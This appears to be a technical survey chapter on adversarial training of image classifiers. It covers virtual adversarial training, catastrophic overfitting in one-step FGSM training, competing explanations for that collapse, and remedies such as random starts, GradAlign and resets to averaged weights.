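Virtual adversarial training trains the network to keep its whole output steady, without using the label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional smoothing with virtual adversarial training*, measured the change in output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities at x and at x + δ. The divergence is zero if the two predictions agree and positive otherwise, so it has its minimum at δ = 0. Its gradient is zero there and gives the sign step no direction.

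The leading term is quadratic. If F is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence at δ = 0, then

$$D(\delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\delta,\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}D(\delta)\approx\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}(F)$$

The worst direction is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue, λmax. Training therefore makes the output less sensitive in the direction where it is most sensitive, whereas one-step training on labelled examples reduces the slope of the loss.

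Power iteration finds this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random direction d by F and rescaling the result to length one. Suppose F has eigenvalues 4 and 1 along two axes, and d = (0.6, 0.8). The curvature along d is 2.08. One multiplication gives (2.4, 0.8), which rescales to (0.95, 0.32), and the curvature along this direction is 3.7. A second round brings it to 3.98, close to the maximum of 4. Miyato and colleagues found one round sufficient in practice. With two classes, one round finds the eigenvector exactly from almost any start, because F then has only one non-zero eigenvalue.

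Training does not require forming F, which would be a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for a CIFAR-10 image. Since the gradient of D is zero at zero displacement, its gradient at a small displacement ξd is approximately ξFd, and backpropagation can compute this gradient directly. A training update needs a forward pass at x, a forward and backward pass at x + ξd to find the direction, and a forward and backward pass at the final perturbed image to update the weights. The amount of computation is therefore close to that of one-step training.

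Because the method does not use labels, it can train on unlabelled images, but it also stabilises wrong predictions as readily as right ones. High confidence can also make the quadratic term misleading. In the one-input example, F is the product of the two class probabilities times k², which is about 20 for k = 10 and 0.45 for k = 100. The more confident classifier therefore looks over 40 times more stable, though the same attack still fools it.

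### Making the inner problem concave

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifiable distributional robustness with principled adversarial training*, changed the inner problem so that gradient steps provably solve it. They replaced the hard limit on the perturbation with a price for distance:

$$\varphi_\lambda(x)=\max_{\delta}\left(J(x+\delta)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2\right)$$

Suppose the gradient of J changes by at most β per unit of Euclidean distance. The loss can then curve upwards at a rate of at most β, while the subtracted penalty curves downwards at rate λ. If λ is larger than β, the expression in brackets is strictly concave and has a single maximum. Because this maximum is unique, Danskin's theorem gives φ an ordinary gradient with respect to the weights.

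For example, suppose changing a single input by δ raises the loss by δ + 10δ², so that β = 20. With λ = 30, the attacker maximises δ − 5δ², which peaks at δ = 0.1 with a value of 0.05. With λ = 15, the attacker would maximise δ + 2.5δ², which has no maximum.

The peak δ* satisfies δ* = ∇J(x + δ*)/λ, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side finds it. Each application shrinks the distance to δ* by a factor of at least λ/β. Starting from zero, the first application gives g/λ, a one-step attack that changes each pixel value in proportion to its gradient instead of by a fixed amount. With λ = 4β, the error is at most a quarter of the length of δ* after one step and a sixteenth after two. One can therefore calculate how many steps are enough in this setting, which nobody can do for a general network and a fixed ball. The first-order penalty also changes from the gradient's norm to its square,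 ‖g‖₂²/(2λ).

The penalty on squared distance also gives a certificate. If an adversary moves all the images by an average squared distance of at most ρ², the average loss is at most the average of φ_λ plus λρ²/2, because the penalty accounts for every unit of squared distance. Under mild conditions, minimising this bound over λ gives the exact worst-case average loss, by the same duality that Stefansson and colleagues use for linear regression. The certificate bounds the average loss under a shared budget, but not the loss on an individual image.

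A penalty λ large enough to guarantee concavity also keeps the perturbation short, because the peak lies within ‖g‖₂/(λ − β) of the image. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball at 8/255 is 1.74 away from a CIFAR-10 image in ℓ2 distance. If the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 5 and its entries have equal size, its ℓ2 norm is about 0.09. With λ = 2β, the peak can then be as far away as that corner only if β is at most 0.052. The theory also requires smooth units, since a ReLU network has no finite β, and for a deep network β is usually unknown. Someone who chooses λ to allow perturbations of the usual size may therefore lose the concavity that justified the method.

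## Why robustness can collapse during one-step training

One-step training can lower the loss on its own examples while the worst-case loss rises, and in deep networks this can happen suddenly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM examples at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass over the training images). The network remained robust to the FGSM attack used in training. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs with different random seeds. Checkpoints saved every 25 batches showed that the steep part of the fall lasted 75 batches.

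Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. Pan counts a run as an instance if its validation curves meet three conditions:

- PGD-10 accuracy drops by more than 30 points in one epoch.
- PGD-10 accuracy stays below 10% for the following three epochs.
- FGSM accuracy remains above 30%.

PGD-10 accuracy must stay low, so brief dips do not count. Runs in which training has broken down altogether do not count either, because FGSM accuracy must stay high.

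### Earlier sightings

Signs of the problem appeared years before it had a name. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a large image network, on ImageNet, replacing half of each batch with one-step adversarial examples. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the attack raised the network's accuracy from 76.6% on unchanged images to 88.7% on images altered by up to 8 of the 255 levels.

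Kurakin and colleagues described a problem they called label leaking, in which a network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it. This can happen because FGSM computes its step from the true label, so the perturbation depends on the label in a simple way that a network can learn to recognise. In logistic regression, for example, the step is −yε·sign(w), so the label +1 always comes with one fixed pattern and −1 with its negative. A linear classifier cannot benefit from the pattern, which always lowers its margin, but a network with hidden layers can learn to use it.

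To prevent label leaking, Kurakin and colleagues stepped towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, which does not require the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on unchanged images and 73.4% on altered ones, a more believable result. But the multi-step version of this attack, with the same budget of 8 levels, still reduced the accuracy of a network trained this way to 3.0%, hardly better than the 1.8% of an ordinary network, so label leaking cannot be the whole explanation. They also noticed that training with a fixed ε produced robustness only to that value, and recommended drawing ε at random for each example.

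Mądry and colleagues saw a similar failure on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At large budgets, their FGSM-trained networks had no robustness to PGD and did poorly even on unchanged images. They blamed label leaking and the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces. At small budgets, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same changes as PGD, so FGSM was a reasonable attack to train against.

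Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) gave a different explanation in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A network can reach a low one-step loss either by being robust throughout the perturbation set or by making its loss so non-linear that the one-step attack finds only harmless changes. They called the non-robust solution a degenerate minimum and noted that a sufficiently flexible network can reach it.

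A small wiggle in the loss can make FGSM step in the wrong direction. Suppose the input is a single number with label +1, and changing it by δ gives a margin of 1 + 20δ − 0.3 sin(100δ). The sine term changes the slope at δ = 0 from 20 to −10. With ε = 0.1, FGSM therefore moves to +0.1, where the margin is 3.16 and the loss has fallen from 0.31 to 0.04. At −0.1 the margin is −1.16, so the prediction is wrong and the loss is 1.44. Training on the FGSM example would correct almost nothing, because the loss there is already low.

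Tramèr and colleagues looked for this effect in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on least-likely-class examples. On 1,000 test images, the loss after a one-step attack was 19% of the loss after a multi-step attack for an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% for the adversarially trained network. The average cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The gradient's average length was 0.10 in the ordinary network and 0.17 in the adversarially trained one, so the gradient had not become small.

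Examples made for the adversarially trained network were also easier for other networks to classify. An ordinary Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples made for the ordinary Inception v3, but 31.1% of those made for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training had therefore weakened the attack as well as making the network more resistant to it. An attacker could do better by using another network's gradient, since the adversarially trained network misclassified 36.3% of the examples made for Inception v4 but 26.6% of those made for itself.

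This is gradient masking, which *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines as the gradient not usefully pointing towards the nearest adversarial examples. It also affects many other defences, and is one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective at first but is later broken.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Their plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. PGD accuracy fell to zero even on the training images because the network had overfitted to the FGSM attack, whereas in ordinary overfitting a network does well on the training images and badly on new ones.

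Wong and colleagues suspected that robustness collapses because FGSM's perturbations lack variety. FGSM changes each pixel value by +ε or −ε, or leaves it unchanged where the gradient is zero, so a network might learn to resist only changes of those sizes. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, more of the changes were between zero and ε in size than when they attacked a robust network, as this explanation predicts.

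Later that year, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the explanation in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained a network with PGD-10 but moved every finished perturbation to a corner of the ball, so the network saw only changes of +ε or −ε, as in FGSM training. Its robustness did not collapse, and it reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Training on corners is therefore harmless if the attack takes several steps to choose the corner.

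### Loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst change exactly if the input gradient is constant throughout the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how far this holds by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point in the ball around it:

$$\text{gradient alignment}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_xJ(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_xJ(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)\right]$$

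Here η is noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε for each pixel value. Alignment is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball, and near 0 if gradients at nearby points are nearly perpendicular.

During FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, robustness collapsed around epoch 23. Until then, the average PGD loss was never more than 1.05 times the average FGSM loss, so a single step raised the loss nearly as much as several steps did. Then, within one epoch, PGD accuracy on test images fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

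The same collapse happened in a network small enough to inspect, which had one convolutional layer of four filters and was trained at ε = 10/255. Each filter applies the same few weights to every patch of the image and feeds the result to a ReLU unit. After the collapse, one filter resembled a Laplace filter, an edge detector that subtracts a pixel's neighbours from the pixel itself. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

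A Laplace filter amplifies noise. A one-dimensional version with weights (−1, 2, −1) outputs 0 on the uniform patch (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), but the change (−ε, +ε, −ε) raises the output to 4ε, or 0.157. A filter that averages the same three values outputs 0.5, and no allowed change can move this by more than ε, or 0.039. If both units have a bias of −0.02, the averaging unit stays on for every allowed change, while the Laplace unit is off at the original patch and on at many points nearby, and the input gradient jumps wherever it switches.

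For a network with a single filter and equal output weights, the alignment at an image depends only on which patches switch the unit on. If n patches do so at x, n′ at x + η, and m at both, then

$$\cos\left(\nabla_xJ(\theta,x,y),\nabla_xJ(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)=\frac{m}{\sqrt{n\,n'}}$$

If 2 patches are on in the original image and 50 in the noisy one, with 1 in common, the alignment is 1/√100 = 0.1.

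Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a one-layer network with random weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5 at any perturbation budget, in the limit of many filters and patches. Their ResNet-18 started at about 0.85. This initial alignment explains why FGSM training works at first.

To test whether the loss of alignment causes the collapse, they added a penalty on it, called GradAlign. With δ̂ for the FGSM perturbation and λ for the strength of the penalty, training minimises the average of

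$$J(\theta,x+\hat\delta,y)+\lambda\left[1-\cos\left(\nabla_xJ(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_xJ(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)\right]$$

Unlike an ordinary gradient penalty, this one depends only on the gradient's direction, so a network cannot reduce it by shrinking the gradient.

GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested up to 16/255, and in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. It also worked on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, training for 200 epochs instead of 30 did not bring the collapse back. Adding the GradAlign penalty also prevented PGD-2 training from collapsing at large budgets. Training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM because the optimiser must differentiate the penalty's input gradients again. In a later comparison reported by Pan, which used the best checkpoint from each run, GradAlign networks kept 48.0% accuracy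 under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 37.3% for plain FGSM training.

This is strong evidence that a collapse requires a loss of alignment, because preventing the loss of alignment also prevented the collapse. It does not explain why training reduces alignment. The CIFAR-10 pattern also did not carry over fully to ImageNet. At 6/255, FGSM training with a random start lost alignment after three epochs, while training without one did not, the reverse of what usually happens on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with other seeds.

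### A peak inside the perturbation set

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) attributed the collapse to training only on the full step, which lowers the loss there but can leave it high at smaller steps in the same direction. In the earlier example, where a change of δ raised the loss by δ − 10δ², a step of 0.05 raised the loss but a step of 0.1 did not. FGSM training with a step of 0.1 would miss that increase. In a real network, the smaller step can change the predicted class even when the full step does not, which Kim and colleagues call decision boundary distortion.

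*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) shows the distortion in a plot of a collapsed network's decisions around an image. The network resists the full-sized perturbation but fails against smaller ones. Kurakin and colleagues may have seen the same symptom in 2016, when they noticed robustness to a single value of ε.

Multi-step attacks also end in the interior of the ball more often after a collapse. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tracked the average ℓ2 length of ten-step Frank-Wolfe perturbations during FGSM training at ε = 8/255. The length fell together with PGD accuracy, but it stayed high throughout training when the model was trained on the ten-step attack instead. The shorter length means the gradient signs had begun to differ from step to step.

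Some images are more likely than others to cause collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided CIFAR-10 into subsets by the size of the input gradient and trained on each with increasing step sizes. The subsets with large gradients collapsed first, and at any given step size, those with small gradients were less likely to collapse.

PGD training with perturbations moved to the corners also omits interior points from the weight updates, but it still computes input gradients in the interior on its way to a corner, so a peak there can change which corner it reaches. The corner experiment may therefore be consistent with Kim and colleagues, although it seems to contradict them. One-step training may fail because it neither trains on interior points nor uses their gradients.

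### Useful but fragile features

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* that a network's loss becomes so non-linear, and its robustness collapses, because the network is taking a shortcut. Some features of an image are easy to learn but too fragile to survive an attack, so a robust network has to combine them with more complex ones. If the training attack stops working, the easy features alone are enough to keep the training loss low.

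The researchers tested this idea by adding a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image. The pattern identified the image's class and moved each pixel value up or down by β, the pattern's strength. An attacker whose budget is at least β can subtract the pattern completely. They then ran FGSM training at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, at which robustness does not collapse when training on the original images.

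| Pattern strength | What happened |
|---|---|
| β well below ε | The network ignored the pattern, and robust accuracy was about the same as on the original images |
| β close to ε | Training collapsed, and robust accuracy fell to zero |
| β well above ε | The pattern alone was enough for high robust accuracy |

For β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the networks were also tested on images without the patterns and on images with another class's pattern. An ordinarily trained network relied only on the patterns and did no better than chance without them. A PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the image. The FGSM-trained network also used both until about epoch 8, when its robustness collapsed and it stopped using the image.

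Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss as its largest second derivative in any direction, averaged over 100 training images. Curvature rose steeply before epoch 8 under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD training but kept rising under FGSM training, to 100 times the PGD value.

They suspected that the network needed the extra curvature to separate the patterns from similar structure in the images. As a control, they removed everything that overlapped with the patterns from each image before adding the patterns. A linear rule could then detect the pattern without interference from the image. The curvature stayed low, and none of the combinations of β and ε they tested caused a collapse.

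Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 also prevented the collapse, at least at the usual budget.

| Budget and images | FGSM training: clean / PGD accuracy | PGD training: clean / PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255, original | 85.6% / 0.0% | 80.9% / 50.6% |
| 8/255, fine detail removed | 81.1% / 47.0% | 80.3% / 49.7% |
| 16/255, original | 76.3% / 0.0% | 68.0% / 29.2% |
| 16/255, fine detail removed | 78.6% / 0.0% | 66.9% / 28.4% |

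The result at 8/255 is consistent with the four-filter network, where the Laplace filter responds to fine detail. At 16/255, however, robustness also collapsed with the filtered images, so fine detail cannot be the only source of fragile features.

These experiments are the best evidence that the data help cause the collapse, because Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues could start or stop it by changing only the images. They also produced the collapse on several other datasets, with a larger network, and with ℓ2 perturbations. It is less certain that unmodified photographs cause a collapse for the same reason. Curvature rises and explodes in the same way during FGSM training on the original CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but nobody can remove the supposed conflict between features from natural images as cleanly as from the artificial ones.

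### A backdoor-like pathway

A backdoor attack poisons the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a fixed pattern of pixels. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that a collapsed network has learned to behave similarly, with part of it responding to a trigger in the FGSM perturbation and the rest classifying the image. This revives the idea of label leaking, with separate pathways for the leaked label and the image.

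A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255 using FGSM with a random start. At its most robust, the network had 54.69% accuracy on clean images, 34.31% under FGSM and 26.01% under PGD-10. After the collapse, it had 80.80% accuracy on clean images, 76.62% under FGSM and 0% under PGD-10.

Zhao and colleagues compared the sign patterns that FGSM produced for different classes. In the stable network the patterns formed a separate group for each class, but after the collapse the groups overlapped completely. They concluded that the gradient no longer reflected the part of the network that recognises image content. They also proposed that each class's perturbations still shared a faint pattern, which served as the trigger. When they added a training term based on each perturbation's distance from the running average for its class, the network did not collapse and ended with 33.99% accuracy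 under PGD-10.

The overlap between classes is hard to reconcile with this account, because a trigger has to identify the class. Zhao and colleagues answer that the trigger is weak compared with the rest of the perturbation. The experiment with the additional term gives their account only modest support, because a term that changes the perturbations could prevent the collapse without removing a trigger.

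High FGSM accuracy is not evidence of a trigger either, because accuracy under an attack that has become harmless should return to about the clean level. On Zhao and colleagues' test images, it stayed slightly below that level. Kurakin and colleagues' network is better evidence of a trigger, because its accuracy under FGSM was 12 points above its clean accuracy, which a harmless perturbation could not explain.

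Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images, a standard way to remove backdoors, restored some robustness, but the network collapsed again. This shows that the damage is reversible but does not establish that it is a backdoor.

### Drift in the weights

To see where the weights go during a collapse, Pan saved the weights w every 100 batches of plain FGSM training, together with their running average w̄. After each batch, w̄ becomes 0.9995w̄ + 0.0005w, so it mostly reflects the last few thousand batches. Before testing, Pan recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics, because the averaged weights otherwise perform at chance.

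The collapse in the run he examined fell between two checkpoints.

| | Last checkpoint before | First checkpoint after | Weight average, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Cosine between training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | not given |

When Pan measured every 50 batches, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped, so the attack's direction degraded before robustness did. Accuracy under PGD-3, with steps of 2/255, rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network. Gradient masking in the collapsed network was enough to make the three-step attack fail.

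The images also failed in a similar order on two separately trained networks, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Of the 1,000 validation images, 16% of those robust at the start failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These early failures had smaller margins to begin with.

Pan's main experiment compared the average with the current weights at 12 checkpoints, six before the collapse and six after. For each pair, he moved in a straight line from one to the other,

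$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

and computed a new attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the six lines that ended at collapsed weights, the network lost 69–77% of its PGD-10 accuracy, mostly beyond α = 0.6. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss.

Gradient descent barely moves the weights along a direction in which the training loss is almost flat. Pan therefore concluded that the weights drift into the collapsed region through random variation between batches, and that the training loss does not push them back.

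An older experiment fits the second half of this conclusion. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) used plain FGSM training but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time and finished robust. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) objects that this remedy comes without an explanation of why PGD helps. According to Pan, the PGD loss rises steeply in the direction of the collapse, so PGD training can push the weights back.

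The evidence for random drift is weaker. All three of Pan's plain FGSM runs collapsed within three epochs of one another, which suggests a systematic push. Pan says the drift in plain FGSM training is biased, although he measured the flat path in that kind of training and his theory assumes no bias.

The theory is also mathematically inconsistent. Pan argues that averaging the weights cancels the drift, assuming that the displacement is stationary, meaning that its typical size does not change over time. But in the same proposition, the expected squared displacement grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the weights do follow a random walk, their average over the whole run also drifts, with an expected squared displacement about a third of that of the final weights.

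The measurements show that weight averaging delays collapse rather than preventing it. In an earlier benchmark, 11 training runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed. The weight average also collapsed in four of them, 6 to 24 epochs later, and survived to the end of training in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, it eventually collapsed in all nine runs for which the delay could be measured.

The 7.5% figure also depends on the choice of loss. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of about 0.64 instead of 1. The lowest possible loss is then about 1.44, while a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.30. If Pan included the smoothing when measuring the loss, a 7.5% change at a loss of 1.9 would be 0.14, about a sixth of that range. The training loss would still change much less along the path than robustness does,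 but more than the percentage suggests.

It is also unclear which layers matter most. Pan found that eight large weight arrays in the later layers accounted for 58% of the squared weight change. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) reports that the earlier layers distort sooner and more severely. The two findings need not conflict, since a small change in an early layer can affect every layer after it. When Pan restored only the arrays that had changed most, PGD-10 accuracy rose from 4.3% to 13.3%. This was far short of the original 40.9%, so the damage was not confined to those arrays.

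### Resetting to the weight average

If the averaged weights stay robust after the current weights have collapsed, training can resume from the average. Pan's rule measures PGD-10 accuracy on validation images after each epoch, and replaces the weights with their average if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far. A run may have at most five resets, at least three epochs apart. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6 points.

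In his main experiments, Pan applied the rule to a one-step method, rather than plain FGSM training, that also penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and altered images, which keeps the average robust for longer. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack without resets. When he used resets, none of the four collapsed, and their accuracy averaged 50.45%. The best earlier one-step method in his comparison reached 50.10%, and PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49%.

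From the same starting point, a reset threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% accuracy, while a threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one epoch and the run ended at 7.94%. By the time of that later reset, the collapse had affected the average too much for the reset to work. A reset at a fixed epoch, chosen with knowledge of when that run would fail, gave 49.99%. This control shows that returning to the average rescues the network, regardless of what triggers the reset.

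The evidence is still limited. Only one of the four main CIFAR-10 runs needed a reset, and four successes are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. Pan's method beat PGD training with weight averaging on CIFAR-100 (27.15% against 26.90%) and Tiny-ImageNet (20.47% against 19.77%), but no resets occurred in those runs, so the gains came from the rest of the method.

Resets also work only if the average is still robust. In plain FGSM training, the average eventually drifted too, and the rule reached only 38.34%. In another failed run, validation accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 59.2% while test accuracy under a 50-step attack fell to 25.6%. The rule could not detect this failure because the network had memorised the validation images. Other remedies aim to prevent the collapse by changing the starting point, the step size or the loss.

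### Which explanations fit together

Most of these accounts describe different parts of the same process. Low gradient alignment, a peak inside the ball and gradient masking all describe a collapsed network. If the gradient changes direction within the ball, a single long step can pass over a peak or head for the wrong corner. The feature account may explain why the curvature increases, and the flat path may explain why the collapse persists. Once FGSM attacks are harmless, training on them is almost the same as training on clean images, which does not restore robustness.

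The accounts differ on whether the perturbation encodes the label. One could test this by computing the FGSM perturbation of a collapsed network with a deliberately wrong label. Adding the perturbation to the image should move the prediction towards that label if the perturbation contains a trigger, but should hardly change the prediction if the gradient is merely masked. Label leaking need not accompany every failure. When Kurakin and colleagues revisited the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues, they found that at most 79 of the 10,000 test labels had leaked.

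Pan also disagrees with Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues about what starts the collapse. If the network is learning a shortcut, the training loss should fall as it does so, and the timing should depend on the data. If the cause is random drift, the loss need not fall, and collapse times should vary widely between seeds. Pan found no lower training loss at the collapsed weights, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM accuracy on test images double, which suggests a large improvement on the training task. Pan's three runs collapsed at similar times, which favours a systematic cause over random drift.

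Repeating Pan's straight-line measurement on the patterned images would compare the two accounts directly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues have one version of the data on which training collapses and another, without the overlap between pattern and image, on which it does not. If both versions have flat directions that destroy robustness, but the weights move along one only when the features overlap, then the data cause that movement and the flatness only allows it. If the directions are flat only when the features overlap, then the conflict between features also causes the flatness.

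## Starting points, step sizes and penalties that prevent collapse

Plain FGSM training computes the gradient at the clean image, then moves each pixel by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign. Most remedies for collapse change where that step starts, how far it goes or which pixel values it moves, and the others change the training loss. The computation each method needs is easiest to compare in full passes, each a forward and a backward pass through the network. Plain FGSM training takes two full passes per batch, one for the attack and one for updating the weights. GradAlign prevents collapse but triples the training time, so researchers have since looked for ways to get the same protection with less computation.

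### A random starting point

Wong and colleagues kept the FGSM step but started it from a random point η, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each pixel value. The step has length α, and clipping brings the total change back inside the budget:

$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\left(\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)$$

The weight update then uses x + δ as usual. Drawing the noise takes almost no time, and the method still needs only two full passes.

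The idea came from "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019. It uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, repeats each batch several times, and carries the last perturbation over to the next batch. A perturbation made for other images should be of little use to the new ones, so Wong and colleagues suspected that carrying it over helped only because the next perturbation then didn't start from zero. They tested this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using a ResNet-18 and a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

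| Training | Step | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

They recommended a step of 1.25ε, or 10/255. Robustness rose with the step size up to that point, and steps longer than 11/255 led to collapse. Their claim that the method is as effective as PGD training is too strong, since PGD-7 was 4.6 points better on the same schedule.

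One-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, while the original PGD-7 code of Mądry and colleagues took about 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of this speedup came from the different network, half-precision arithmetic and learning-rate schedule that Wong and colleagues also used. Their learning rate rises once and then falls, which cuts the number of epochs needed. With the same changes, PGD-7 took 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack alone made training only 2.8 times faster.

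On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, a ResNet-50 reached 43.4% robust accuracy after 12 hours of one-step training on four GPUs. Free training took 52 hours to reach 43.3%, but its clean accuracy was higher (64.4% against 60.9%). At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 30.2% with one-step training and 31.1% with free training.

A network can resist PGD because its gradients are misleading, so Wong and colleagues also used integer programming to check exactly whether any change within ε = 0.1 could make two small MNIST networks misclassify an image. They verified 96.8% of the images for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. This rules out gradient masking for these networks at ε = 0.1, but the method is too slow for CIFAR-10 networks or even for MNIST at ε = 0.3.

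They also proposed early stopping for runs that collapse. At the end of each epoch, they run a five-step PGD attack on one training batch. If robustness has suddenly dropped, they stop training and keep the last robust weights. This gave 38.86% robust accuracy for the zero start and 40.38% for the 16/255 step. Clean accuracy was only about 71% in both cases because training ended early. Pan instead resets to the weight average, which lets training continue.

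The random start only postpones the collapse to larger perturbation budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget for CIFAR-10 training from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues saw it fail at 8/255 with a wider network or on CIFAR-100.

### Does the random start help only by shortening the step?

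Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that a random start helps because clipping makes the average perturbation shorter, not because of the randomness itself. The loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance.

The following calculation shows how much shorter, with changes measured in units of ε and a positive gradient entry. The noise is uniform between −1 and 1, so after a step of 1.25 the change is uniform between 0.25 and 2.25. With probability 0.625 it exceeds 1 and clipping returns it to 1. Otherwise it is uniform between 0.25 and 1, with a mean of 0.625. The mean change is 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.625 ≈ 0.86. With a step of 1, half of the values end at 1 and the rest average 0.5, so the mean is 0.75.

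| Perturbation | Mean change | Root-mean-square change | Mean progress along the gradient signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | ε | ε | ε |
| Random start, step ε | 0.75ε | 0.82ε | 0.75ε |
| Random start, step 1.25ε | 0.86ε | 0.89ε | 0.86ε |
| Random start, step 2ε | ε | ε | ε |
| N-FGSM | 1.25ε | 1.53ε | ε |

The root-mean-square change determines a perturbation's Euclidean length. At ε = 8/255, the recommended random start produces perturbations of the same length as a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with that step and no noise, and reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full FGSM step, all with early stopping. Training with a step of 2ε collapsed, which is also consistent with their argument, because such a step always ends at a corner of the ball, where the perturbation is longest.

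This is good evidence that shortening the step is enough to prevent collapse at 8/255, but several other results suggest that step length doesn't explain everything.

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Wong and colleagues compared uniform noise with R+FGSM, an earlier method from Tramèr and colleagues that starts at a corner of a ball of radius ε/2. After a full step and clipping, the root-mean-square change is 0.79ε with R+FGSM and 0.82ε with uniform noise. But R+FGSM's robust accuracy averaged 26.5% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points, while uniform noise gave 86.2% with almost no variation.

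*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* compared random-start perturbations made with different step sizes after stretching each to the length of a plain FGSM step. At ε = 8/255, training avoided collapse with all step sizes up to 0.75ε. The 0.75ε step gave 43.8% robust accuracy, 9.75 points more than the 0.25ε step, whose stretched perturbation was mostly noise. At ε = 12/255, training collapsed with the 0.75ε step but not with 0.25ε or 0.5ε. The direction of the perturbation therefore matters even at equal length, and less noisy directions give more robustness but lead to collapse at a smaller ε.

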